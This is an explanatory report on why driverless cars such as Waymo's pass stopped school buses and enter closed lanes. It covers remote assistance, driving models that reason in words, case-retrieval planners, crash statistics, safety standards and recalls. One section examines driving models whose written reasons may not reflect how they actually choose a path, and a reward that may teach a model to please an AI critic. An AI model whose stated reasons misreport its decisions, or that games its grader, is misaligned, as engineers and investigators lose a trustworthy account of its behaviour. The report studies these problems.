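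### Borrowing a person's recognition

When a driverless car sends a remote agent a request about a scene, the agent recognises the situation in place of the software. Waymo explains in its letter to Senator Markey that its car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently go on. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent with the right training. Requests range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Waymo says that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before anyone answers.

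The letters contain little about what the agents see. The robotaxi company Zoox mentions "visual or audio information". Waymo's agents have to pass tests for colour blindness and spatial recognition. About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A rough calculation shows why the false-alarm rate matters to these people. Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week. If they average 20 mph, about 1,200 are moving at any moment. With the detector from the base-rate example, they would send about 4,300 alarms an hour, or about one a minute to each of the 70 or so agents on duty. The agents might keep up in a normal hour, but not during an event like San Francisco's power cut. More than 99 per cent of the alarms would be false, so "carry on" would nearly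 always be the right answer, and an agent could easily give it out of habit when the alarm was real. Waymo doesn't publish its request rate.

#### What the companies would not disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies several questions, including how often their vehicles get remote help. All seven refused to disclose this, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* and other coverage attribute the document to the Senate, but it comes from Markey's office, not a committee. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation.

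Waymo argued that the raw number of requests doesn't matter, since the car resolves most of them on its own. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies' figures aren't comparable. Both points are reasonable, but the companies could publish how often a car acts on a person's answer and how often that answer is wrong. Markey's report contains no error rates for any company. Without such figures, people outside the companies can't tell how much of the recognition comes from people or how good it is.

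The report covers delays on the connection in more detail. Typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 from car to agent at Motional, another robotaxi developer, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. These differences hardly matter for advice, which takes seconds anyway, but a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, according to the report. Tesla's refusal to give a figure is therefore more serious than Aurora's, because Tesla's staff can drive a car directly.

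Markey also criticises Waymo for using overseas agents without US driving licences. His concern about local knowledge is plausible, since the rules for passing a school bus differ even between states. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working in Michigan, so that incident is not evidence against the overseas agents.

Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car waiting for help arguably drops to SAE Level 2 for "a few tens of seconds". The comparison is imperfect, because a Level 2 driver watches the road continuously and can brake without waiting for the car to ask a question. But SAE's definition of the driving task includes recognising and classifying objects and events, so a remote agent who decides whether a school bus is showing its signals is doing part of that task, even if she never touches a control.

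#### A question about one feature

In Austin, the car asked the agent whether the vehicle was "a school bus with active signals", and she wrongly said no. Even a correct answer to this question can lead a car to drive on when it should stop. If children are climbing out of a white van, "no" is correct because the van is not a school bus. It is also correct if a school bus's lamps and stop arms have failed while children are crossing. The question directs the agent's attention to the signals, and her answer can't include anything else she notices, such as a child waiting on the kerb.

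May Mobility's vehicles instead propose a driving choice, and the agent approves it or suggests another. An agent asked to approve "drive past this vehicle now" could refuse because of the child, even if the software had no category for her reason. Reviewing a proposal would probably take longer than checking a lamp, and agents could still approve proposals out of habit.

Engineers could also make the car accept "wait" at once, but act on "go" only if its own sensors showed nothing against it. The companies told Markey that their software already ignores unsafe advice. He rightly argues in his report that the Austin incident casts doubt on this.

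#### No doubt, no question

Waymo's agents don't monitor the cars, so they can help only when the software detects some uncertainty. Suppose a fleet's software would misjudge 100 stopping situations on its own. If it requests help in time in 60 of them, and agents are right 95 per cent of the time, the agents correct 57. Perfect agents would correct only three more, whereas the original agents would correct 76 if the software requested help in time in 80 of the situations.

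A remote agent is least useful when the software is confidently wrong. Cruise's software misclassified a collision as a side impact and began pulling over before any agent could advise it. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a ramp without recognising them, and a car that hasn't recognised a sign won't request help interpreting it.

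## Driving models that reason in words and recall past cases

Remote agents can help only when a car's software detects a problem, so the software has to get better at recognising what a scene means. Some researchers train a driving model to reason about the scene in words before it plans a path. Others have software look up similar past cases and adapt what drivers did in them. Both approaches sound a lot like what Mitchell asked for in 2021. Most of these systems use language models, which have since improved greatly, including on the kind of puzzle she used to show what was missing.

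### Puzzles no machine could solve in 2021

In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test that no AI system could handle at the time. An ARC puzzle shows coloured grids before and after some change, such as all the squares of one colour moving to the right, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. Mitchell considers this an analogy problem. With only a couple of examples, a program can't learn statistical patterns and has to find an abstract description of the change.

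AI models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified scores of 98 per cent on them and 92.5 per cent on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's own table from September 2026 gives 95 per cent on the harder set. Mitchell had doubted that language models would learn this kind of abstraction from more data. The scores count against her view, even though today's models also differ in other ways, notably in generating long chains of reasoning before they answer.

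They don't settle the matter, because a correct answer doesn't show how a model found it. In the same interview, Mitchell described a cycle in which one team's network gets 80 per cent on a set of analogy problems, and another team then finds statistical quirks that let the network succeed without generalising. Researchers can check for this by changing a problem's surface details while keeping its underlying relations the same.

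In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the analogy problems they tried, including letter strings like Copycat's. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Martha Lewis and Mitchell altered the problems, for example by reordering the alphabet so that each letter had a new successor. On simple letter strings, people still did well, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. On harder ones, both people and models did poorly even before the change.

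The sharp fall suggests that the models relied partly on familiar material. But an unfamiliar alphabet also makes the order of the letters harder to track, so a model could identify the right analogy and still pick the wrong letter.

#### Irrelevant details and uncertain values

Tests like these usually give a language model an exact description of the problem, which a car's cameras can't provide. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) simulated imperfect perception using Raven's matrices, a standard type of intelligence test. The solver sees rows of panels, works out the rule each row follows, and picks the missing panel from eight candidates. The models received the panels as numbers describing attributes such as size and colour.

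The group first lengthened each row to ten panels and allowed values up to 1,000. It then added ten random attributes irrelevant to the answer. In another version, it replaced each exact value with probabilities for the true value and its two neighbours. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by two reasoning models and by ARLC, a program designed for such puzzles. ARLC's figure is its best result over several training runs.

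| Version | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 | ARLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 86.6 | 80.6 | 98.6 |
| Longer rows and more values | 81.0 | 82.8 | 98.3 |
| The same, with irrelevant attributes | 69.8 | 77.0 | 98.8 |
| The same, with uncertain values | 75.6 | 63.0 | 85.3 |
| The same, with both | 17.0 | 23.2 | 88.0 |

Each complication lowered scores moderately by itself, but together they brought the language models' scores close to the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing. Giving o3-mini more time to reason raised its score only to 31 per cent.

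The true value always had a probability above one half, so a solver could have recovered it by taking the most likely value each time. ARLC coped much better with the uncertain values, but unlike a language model, it can't move to a different kind of problem.

Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities made the prompts much longer, which may have impaired the models' reasoning. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures don't cover the models that now do well on ARC. But the combination that the two tested models failed on is normal in driving, because a street contains hundreds of irrelevant details and perception software is never completely sure of the relevant ones.

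### A model that writes its reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chip company Nvidia that generates a written reason and then a path. Such a system is called a vision-language-action model because it extends a vision-language model with an output that can control a vehicle.

The model receives two seconds of images along with the car's recent movement. In Nvidia's experiments, the images came from two forward cameras, one with a wide view and one with a long view. An encoder cuts each image into patches and turns them into tokens, the units a language model processes. The vision-language part then generates a short explanation, which Nvidia calls a chain of causation. For example, at a junction where every road has a stop sign, the explanation was that the car was stopping because of the sign and the oncoming traffic, and that it had to yield because a black SUV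 and a white pickup truck were in the junction.

A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. It begins with random numbers in place of a plan and improves them in ten steps:

$$\mathbf{a}_{t+0.1} = \mathbf{a}_t + 0.1\,\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{a}_t, \text{observations}, \text{reason})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the unfinished plan, a list of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the network's estimate of how to change it. The network learned to do this by training on human drivers' plans mixed with random noise. A simple model of the car's motion converts the finished plan into positions a tenth of a second apart.

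The plan covers about six seconds. A car travelling at 40 mph takes almost exactly that long to stop when braking gently at 3 m/s², so the model can plan a comfortable stop only if it recognises the need for one early enough.

#### Where the reasons come from

Nvidia trained the model on video from 80,000 hours of driving, and labelled 700,000 segments with decisions and their causes. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. The labeller first lists the possible causes visible in two seconds of video, then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did. This order keeps the labeller from attributing a driver's decision to something that had not yet happened. But the labeller is still inferring the cause from the video, and the driver may have had a different reason.

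The causes can be anything in the scene, but the labeller has to choose the decision from a fixed list. One entry covers stopping at fixed points, including red lights and the rules for school buses and railway crossings. Another covers yielding to pedestrians and other road users. Children climbing out of a white van would fit the second entry, so the model could wait for them without a new category, provided it had learned that they might cross. Floodwater has no obvious entry, so a labeller would have to put a stop for it under one meant for something else, much as a closed-set classifier has to label a carpet as a pedestrian or a vehicle.

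Two seconds of history is probably long enough to show that a lamp is flashing. But if a child walked behind the van five seconds ago, the model's input no longer contains her, though a human driver would remember her.

#### Results on recorded and simulated drives

Nvidia compared versions of the model that differed in what they generated before the path. Each version proposed six paths, and Nvidia measured the average distance between the best of the six and the path the human driver took. The table gives these distances in metres for the smallest version, which also received the planned route.

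| What the model generates before the path | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| A list of manoeuvres | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| A decision and its causes | 0.794 | 0.868 |

Giving reasons helped most in difficult scenes, where the error fell by nearly 13 per cent. About half of that improvement came from naming the manoeuvres without giving their causes. The error measure is also weak for judging stopping, because a model that proposed five paths past a school bus and one that stopped could score as well as a model whose six paths all stopped, although a car can follow only one path.

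In a closed-loop test, the model's choices affect what happens next. Nvidia ran one in a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, using 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. Compared with the version that generated only paths, the reasoning model left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters with other road users. The other road users followed their recorded movements regardless of what the car did.

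These results support the claim that written reasons improve driving in hard scenes, but neither count would include most of the missed stops in Austin, because a car can pass a school bus without leaving the road or coming close to anyone. A test of Mitchell's argument would also have to separate appearance from relations, which scenarios chosen for dense interactions between road users don't do.

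### Looking up a similar case

The analogy argument says that people use past experience, and retrieval systems do this explicitly. Chang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Driving-RAG*, describe one that searches a library of traffic scenes and gives the best matches to a language model. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the general name for this method.)

The system first encodes the scene. It represents each moment as a graph in which vehicles and points on the road are nodes, and the links record relative positions such as "front" or "rear left". A neural network converts the sequence of graphs into 64 numbers. During training, it adjusts these numbers to reduce

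$$\left(d(\mathbf{s}_x, \mathbf{s}_y) - d_{xy}\right)^2$$

for pairs of scenes $x$ and $y$. Here $d(\mathbf{s}_x, \mathbf{s}_y)$ is the distance between their codes, and $d_{xy}$ comes from a slower method that compares the graphs directly and can stretch time, so that a slow merge matches a quick one. The slower method takes almost a second, whereas the network takes less than 20 milliseconds.

The system then searches its library of stored scenes. Most are ordinary and nearly identical, so it keeps only a sample of those and concentrates on the rare ones. If the closest match is too different from the new scene, the system adds the new scene to the library.

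To adapt the past cases to the present scene, the system first discards those whose vehicles and lanes are related differently. It puts the rest into a prompt, and the language model GPT-4o-mini plans a path using them as a reference. Chang and colleagues tested this on hundreds of scenes from recorded traffic at an intersection and on a motorway with ramps. The table gives the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds, and the share of plans that led to a collision.

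| Cases in the prompt | Intersection: distance | Intersection: collisions | Motorway: distance | Motorway: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 m | 4.8% | 4.94 m | 4.9% |
| Random | 1.80 m | 4.8% | 2.28 m | 4.0% |
| Similar | 1.58 m | 2.6% | 1.83 m | 1.9% |
| Similar, after discarding mismatches | 1.47 m | 1.1% | 1.74 m | 1.9% |

On the motorway, random cases provided most of the improvement in distance, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini benefited mainly from having any examples of human driving. Similarity mattered more for collisions, but with only hundreds of scenes, the difference between 2.6 and 1.1 per cent is just a few crashes.

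Retrieving past cases helped when the model was too cautious and when it wasn't cautious enough. In one intersection scene, the model headed against the traffic without the cases, but yielded at the stop line with them. In one motorway scene, it drove so slowly without the cases that it obstructed a vehicle merging behind it, and the cases brought its speed closer to a human driver's.

#### Similar in what respect?

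The search in Driving-RAG doesn't use appearance. A yellow bus and a white van in the same position produce the same links, and a billboard isn't in the graph. In Gentner's terms, the system matches relations, which Situate's rivals couldn't do. But these relations cover only position and movement. The graph doesn't represent children or record why a vehicle has stopped, so the system could match a bus letting pupils off with a bus stuck behind a broken-down car. Waymo blamed roughly this confusion for its cars' behaviour in Austin.

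In *Planning Automated Driving with Accident Experience Referencing and Common-sense Inferencing*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a library of accidents instead. They used 1.6 million American crash records from 1975 to 2018. Each record has coded entries for details such as the light, the speed limit, the pedestrian's position, and whether a school bus or railway crossing was involved. Their software groups similar crashes, matches the present scene to a group, and predicts how severe an accident would be. The output is a warning, and a separate planner has to decide how to respond.

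Some of these entries record relations and others record attributes, but the method treats them all as items in a list and doesn't map one scene onto another. The entry for school buses also wouldn't help with the van unless a police officer had recorded the resemblance.

The software correctly distinguished severe crashes from milder ones 92 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of the test cases were severe, so labelling every crash severe would have been right 80 per cent of the time. When it had to choose among five levels of severity, it was right 51 per cent of the time. Some of the entries, such as the type of pedestrian crash, become known only once the crash is happening. Every record is of a crash, so although the software could learn which crashes are worst, it had no examples of similar scenes that ended safely and could not learn which scenes are likely to end in a crash.

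DiLu, a 2024 system by Wen and colleagues, learns from its own driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by Nvidia researchers (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports that DiLu puts remembered experiences into the prompt of a GPT model, and that its success rate rises as its memory grows. The tests were closed-loop, but they used a simplified motorway simulator with no children or flooded roads to recognise.

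When a library stores cases as written descriptions, the wording determines which cases count as similar. A scene described as "children are getting out of a van" is close to "pupils are leaving a school bus", but the same scene described as "white van, four pedestrians" is not. Mitchell's old complaint about hand-written descriptions applies here too, because the person or model writing the description has to recognise the relation between the children and the van before the search can use it.

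### Whether the words steer the car

A model might write a good reason to stop and then drive on. Tang and colleagues call the main risk post-hoc rationalisation, where the text looks like reasoning but a separate part of the system produced the action. Alpamayo's design allows this. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the action expert can access everything the vision-language model has processed, including the images, the car's past movement and the text. It could learn to ignore the text and plan from the images.

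Nvidia responded by adding a further stage of training that rewards agreement between the model's text and its planned path. Software converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and gives the model a point if the two match. By Nvidia's measure, this improved consistency by 37 per cent. But the software checks only what the car does, not the stated reason for it. If the text gives a red light as the reason for stopping and the car stops, the model gets its point even if the real cause was a lorry ahead.

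Another reward, for the quality of the reasoning, does cover causes. A second AI model compares the text with the reference explanation and scores it from 0 to 5. Nvidia reports a 45 per cent improvement in reasoning, but it measured this with the same kind of AI critic, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to write text that such critics score highly.

Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. They had people evaluate a leading driving model of this type and found that better reasoning did not consistently go with a better path. Their training method made the reasoning more faithful, by a small 4 per cent over existing alignment methods and by 18 per cent over training on path errors alone, with competitive driving performance.

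The more direct test is to interfere with the model. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes changing the meaning of the text and measuring how the path responds. It also proposes removing from the image an object the model selected in its reasoning, then having the model reason and plan again. Suppose a model's stated reason for stopping is the children beside the van. If researchers erase the children and the car still stops, something else in the image probably caused the stop.

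Written reasoning can be useful even when it is unfaithful. Tang and colleagues suggest that it may be most valuable during training, when it teaches the network which parts of a scene matter. The car could then drive better even if the text it produced while driving had no effect on its actions. But that text would be poor evidence in an investigation, and engineers couldn't assume that correcting the written reason would correct the driving.

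### Distances and look-alikes in language

Language is also poorly suited to geometry. "A pedestrian is near the kerb" could describe someone half a metre or three metres from the car's path. Tang and colleagues warn that a plausible chain of reasoning can be unsafe if it misplaces a pedestrian or ignores a blind spot. The Cruise car in San Francisco did more harm after its first stop because its software had the wrong position for the woman it had hit. A fluent account based on that position would have been just as wrong.

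Tang and colleagues add that similarity in language differs from similarity in action. The words "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" have little in common, but a driver needs to avoid both objects. Conversely, "a school bus is stopped with its lights flashing" and "a school bus is stopped with its lights off" are almost the same sentence, but only the first calls for a stop. A model that judges scenes by their descriptions could therefore still rely on surface similarity, in wording rather than appearance.

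Developers have responded by keeping the geometry out of the text. Alpamayo's action expert works with accelerations and curvatures, so the text only has to supply the decision and its causes. Other systems bring the image back into the reasoning. RIV-CoT, for example, retrieves close-up crops of the scene and inserts them between its written steps. This resembles Forbus and colleagues' suggestion that an analogy could prompt a vision system to look again. Tang and colleagues report that RIV-CoT scored 68.8 out of 100 on a test of questions about driving scenes, so it still makes many mistakes even with the crops. The test also measures only answers, and a model that correctly locates a pedestrian may still plan an unsafe path around her.

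### Time to think

Large models can be too slow at generating text for use in driving. When Qiu and colleagues gave their common-sense model the sentence "a ball is rolling at the intersection", its suggestions for what might happen next included a car hitting a person. That inference is right, but it took five to six seconds on an ordinary computer, during which a car at 40 mph would travel about 100 m.

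Alpamayo-R1 is much faster. Nvidia reports a total delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, and a car at that speed travels less than 2 m in that time. The model's explanations are short, and its action expert refines the whole path at once, which is substantially faster than generating 128 numbers one after another. Some written reasoning can therefore fit into a driving system, but a long deliberation might not.

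Some developers speed up the reasoning by replacing text with numbers that people can't read. In a comparison that Tang and colleagues cite, a system called OneVL took 4.46 seconds to produce a plan this way, against 6.58 seconds with written reasoning, and its driving score was slightly higher. Even the shorter time is too long to react to a child who runs out from between parked cars. Replacing the text also prevents people from checking what the model took into account.

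Fast-and-slow designs leave routine driving to a quick system and use slower reasoning where it seems worthwhile. One version of DriveVLM pairs a vision-language model with a conventional driving system. On recorded drives, its planned path was on average 0.31 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.40 m for the vision-language model alone. AdaThinkDrive learned to write out its reasoning only when a scene requires it.

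This saves time in easy scenes, but the quick part has to recognise that a scene is hard. If it treats the white van as an ordinary parked vehicle, the slow part never reasons about the children. A car has the same problem when it decides whether to contact a remote agent. Running the slow part continuously, in parallel with the quick one, would avoid the problem but would need more computing. The car would then get a late answer for every scene, but soon enough for smoke 150 m ahead or a bus that is already standing still.

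### What runs on public roads

Most of this work is research. Driving-RAG has planned paths for recorded traffic, DiLu has driven in a simulator, and the accident library is a concept with offline tests. Alpamayo-R1 has driven a car on city streets in a demonstration. *Alpamayo-R1* presents the model as a step towards Level 4 driving. The road tests establish the model's speed, but they can't show how often it would miss a rare situation that calls for stopping.

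Waymo has gone furthest in putting such a model into service. In its published design, the vision-language part warns of situations that imply a stop, such as a burning vehicle. Yet a Waymo car passed a loading school bus in March 2026, and others drove into closed freeway lanes that November. Waymo has not said what the vision-language part detected in those cases, or whether it influenced the path. It may have failed to recognise the situation, or recognised it and been outweighed by the rest of the software.

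## What the failures mean for putting driverless cars on the road

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and entered closed lanes during the same months when, by the company's figures, they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Two California regulators have drawn opposite conclusions. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Three months later the state's DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

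### Waymo's crash record

In September 2026 Waymo published results for 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,030. The cars also had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

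Waymo did this analysis itself. It published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, and has since applied the same method to new data. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because Waymo must report its crashes to NHTSA and publishes its mileage.

Waymo explains the human baseline in an earlier edition, which covers 170.7 million miles up to December 2025. The company divides the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates by the miles people drive there, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

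That last correction is a national estimate, and local reporting may differ. In the earlier edition, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the corrected baseline of 3.90. Without the correction, the baseline would be 2.65 and the reduction would still be 73 per cent.

Serious crashes are rarer, so the comparison with the baseline is less precise for them. By the end of 2025 Waymo's cars had been in about three, compared with 38 expected from the baseline. Because of chance, the true rate could be nearly three times as high as the observed one, which would still be about 77 per cent below the baseline. The record is still too short to compare deaths alone. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles.

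A more serious criticism is that the baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating it shows that roads get safer when Waymo's cars replace average drivers, but not that the cars drive better than a sober person who is paying attention. Waymo acknowledges that nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so it can't calculate their crash rate. The baseline also makes no adjustment for the time of day. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The baseline leaves out freeways, so it can't support an argument for letting the cars back onto them.

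The smallest improvement in injury crashes, 44 per cent, was in rear-end collisions. Needless stops could be part of the reason, but the totals don't show how often the Waymo car was in front or why it had slowed.

Absolute numbers can give the opposite impression. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper's own analysis found that the crash rate per mile was falling. There is good evidence that these cars crash less than people do on city streets, and none of the criticisms comes close to overturning that conclusion.

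### Why a good average doesn't settle the matter

Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, rather than on average. A person who had driven past dozens of school buses could not avoid the tickets by pointing to an otherwise excellent record. Waymo knew about the problem, had already failed to fix it, and kept its cars running at school hours after the Austin school district asked it to stop. Koopman adds that most of the miles behind Waymo's record came from earlier versions of its software.

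A reader commenting on Koopman's later article about the federal investigation asked whether driverless cars aren't a worthwhile trade if they are much safer overall and worse in a few rare situations. Most human drivers break several traffic rules a day. Waymo could add, as it told NHTSA in its recall filing, that its cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed the buses. A human driver who passes a bus may not have noticed it.

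Both sides can be right about the facts, because a rare situation hardly affects an average. Suppose a fleet covers 4 million miles a week and meets 3,000 stopped school buses. It wrongly passes 1 per cent of them, and one pass in 1,000 injures a child. That is 30 illegal passes a week and, over a 36-week school year, about one injured child. At 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet has nearly three a week from all other causes. The school bus injuries would lower its advantage over human drivers from 81.8 to 81.6 per cent, a change too small to detect in the injury statistics, which would also leave out the passes that injured no one.

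Waymo also doesn't have to accept failures around school buses in exchange for fewer crashes overall. Most of the crashes its cars avoid are at junctions or involve pedestrians and cyclists, and the cars would still avoid them if they waited for every stopped school bus. A good average is a reason to keep the fleet on the road, but it doesn't justify a fault the company could avoid separately. Koopman's rule can't be applied to every situation, though, because no one can list them all, and a car that saved many lives could fail it because of a single oddity. The rule works best for situations that are common, dangerous and already known, such as a stopped school bus.

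### Are people any better?

Human drivers illegally pass many school buses. If the national estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year is right and there are about half a million school buses, drivers illegally pass each bus about once every two school days on average. In Austin, cameras on 519 buses record about 7,000 illegal passes a year, or one per bus every 13 school days. Neither figure is the share of drivers who fail to stop, which would also require a count of those who stop.

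Koopman compares violations per vehicle instead. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, a rate of 12 per cent. The city has about 700,000 residents and roughly two cars per household, and he puts the rate for human-driven cars at around 1 per cent. He concludes that Waymo's cars do perhaps ten times worse.

But a robotaxi drives much further than a private car. Waymo lists 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin up to the end of 2025, and by then the district had counted about 21 violations, or 2 per million miles. If Austin has 560,000 private cars and each covers 12,000 miles a year, people commit about 1 per million miles. Both rates are too low, because Waymo's miles include months before the district began counting and people's miles include freeways, where school buses don't stop. Waymo's cars were therefore probably worse than people in 2025, though it is unclear by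 how much, and the figures don't support the company's confidence that they were better.

Koopman also quotes an Austin police official who said that about 98 per cent of drivers who got a ticket did not get a second one that semester. He takes this as a sign that people learn from tickets. However, few drivers would get a second ticket even if tickets had no effect, because cameras seldom record the offence for any one driver. If 7,000 violations fell at random on 560,000 cars, only about 1 per cent of the drivers caught once would be caught again.

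His point about repetition is stronger for Waymo. All its cars run much the same software, so a violation by one is evidence about the others, and the company can correct them all at once. Violations that continue after a correction show a weakness in how Waymo tests its fixes, which also matters for faults unrelated to buses.

### How many clean encounters prove a fix?

Suppose a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus with probability $p$ at each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

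$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, a company therefore needs 30,000 encounters with no failure. If its fleet has 3,000 encounters a week, that takes ten school weeks. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters, or nearly 16 weeks.

After Waymo's fix of November 2025, the count would have ended within two weeks, when a car passed another bus. By mid-January there had been about five violations in Austin alone. If the whole fleet met 3,000 buses a week, except during two weeks of holidays, it would have met about 18,000 by then, so the failure rate was at least 1 in 3,600.

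Waymo's later record looks better. The company reports no citations from March to November 2026, a period with about 20 weeks of school, or 60,000 encounters at the same rate. A clean record over that many encounters would put the failure rate below 1 in 20,000. But if bus cameras covered only a tenth of them, the limit would be 1 in 2,000. Encounters on the same streets in the same light also aren't fully independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent encounters would.

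A change in the software can also make earlier encounters irrelevant. According to the recall filing, the school bus defect appeared only with the release of August 20, 2025, although the features behind it were older. The next release named in the filing came 11 weeks later, on November 5, which was barely enough time for a ten-week count. Waymo's crash statistics combine all releases. The company says this is normal practice in road safety research, where separate groups would be too small to analyse. Combining releases is reasonable for an average over all driving, but that average can't be used to predict how the current release will behave near a school bus.

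Engineers can test new software without starting from scratch by replaying recorded encounters through it and checking whether it would keep the car stopped. This should work well for a waiting car, because a stationary bus won't react to what the car does. But replay only covers situations the fleet has recorded.

### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with harm from vehicles in which nothing has broken. The software runs as designed, but the design is not good enough for the situation. Under the standard, a developer sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

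| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| **Known scenario** | It waits at a red light | It stops for a school bus and sets off too early |
| **Unknown scenario** | It slows for something no engineer had thought of | It drives past children climbing out of a van, which no engineer had thought of |

The developer tries to shrink both cells on the right. Engineers change the design to address known hazards, then test it. They have to search for unknown hazards, using long road tests, randomly varied simulations and reports from cars in service. A hazard they find moves to the top row, where they can fix it. Better recognition could also move scenarios from right to left along the bottom row without anyone having to discover them first, as would happen with the van if the car recognised relational similarity.

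UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It lists many hazards for the developer to consider, requires an independent assessment, and calls for the company to monitor its cars for signs that an assumption in the argument was wrong. Koopman, who led the drafting, considers the school bus incidents a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. He has both unusual expertise and a stake in how companies use such arguments. Waymo says it uses its safety case, rather than its crash statistics, to establish whether a car is safe enough, so even by the company's own account the statistics don't answer Koopman's criticism.

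Neither standard specifies a test of whether a car recognises that it should stop in a situation nobody foresaw. Each calls for the developer to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could do this by citing miles driven, without separating new kinds of situation from old ones. No federal rule requires companies to follow either standard.

A more direct test would be to review every first encounter with a new kind of unusual situation. The fleet in the earlier long-tail example came across about 18 new kinds a week, so it would take about 17 weeks to collect 300 first encounters. If the cars handled all 300 safely, the $3/n$ rule would put the failure rate for such encounters below 1 per cent. But first encounters are hard to find, because a car that has mistaken a new scene for an ordinary one won't mark the recording for review.

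### Recalls, one category at a time

The United States doesn't approve a car's driving ability before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for things such as brakes and lamps, and NHTSA can require a recall if it later finds a safety defect. In early 2026, Koopman proposed testing whether an automated driving system stops for a school bus, a red light or a railway crossing, which no federal standard did at the time. Such tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road, but developers would know their contents in advance.

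A recall has to define the defect, and Waymo has done this by type of scene, filing separate recalls for school buses, floods, freeway construction and police officers directing traffic. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese summary of the November 2026 filings, describes the collision behind the police officer recall. In May a Waymo car correctly stopped for an officer's hand signal. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer, and once the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software had not retained the instruction while the officer was out of sight.

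This collision happened six months after Waymo installed its school bus fix. The two failures probably had different causes in the software, but in both, the car stopped when someone told it to, then set off while the instruction still applied. A person who had learned from the bus to stay stopped could apply that lesson to the officer by analogy. Engineers could do the same by making the car obey any instruction to stop until there is evidence that the instruction has ended. The recall process doesn't require them to look for similar failures.

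Recalls also come only after incidents have happened. But they create a public record, and NHTSA can reopen the matter if a remedy fails, as it has done with the school buses.

### Taking cars off some roads at some times

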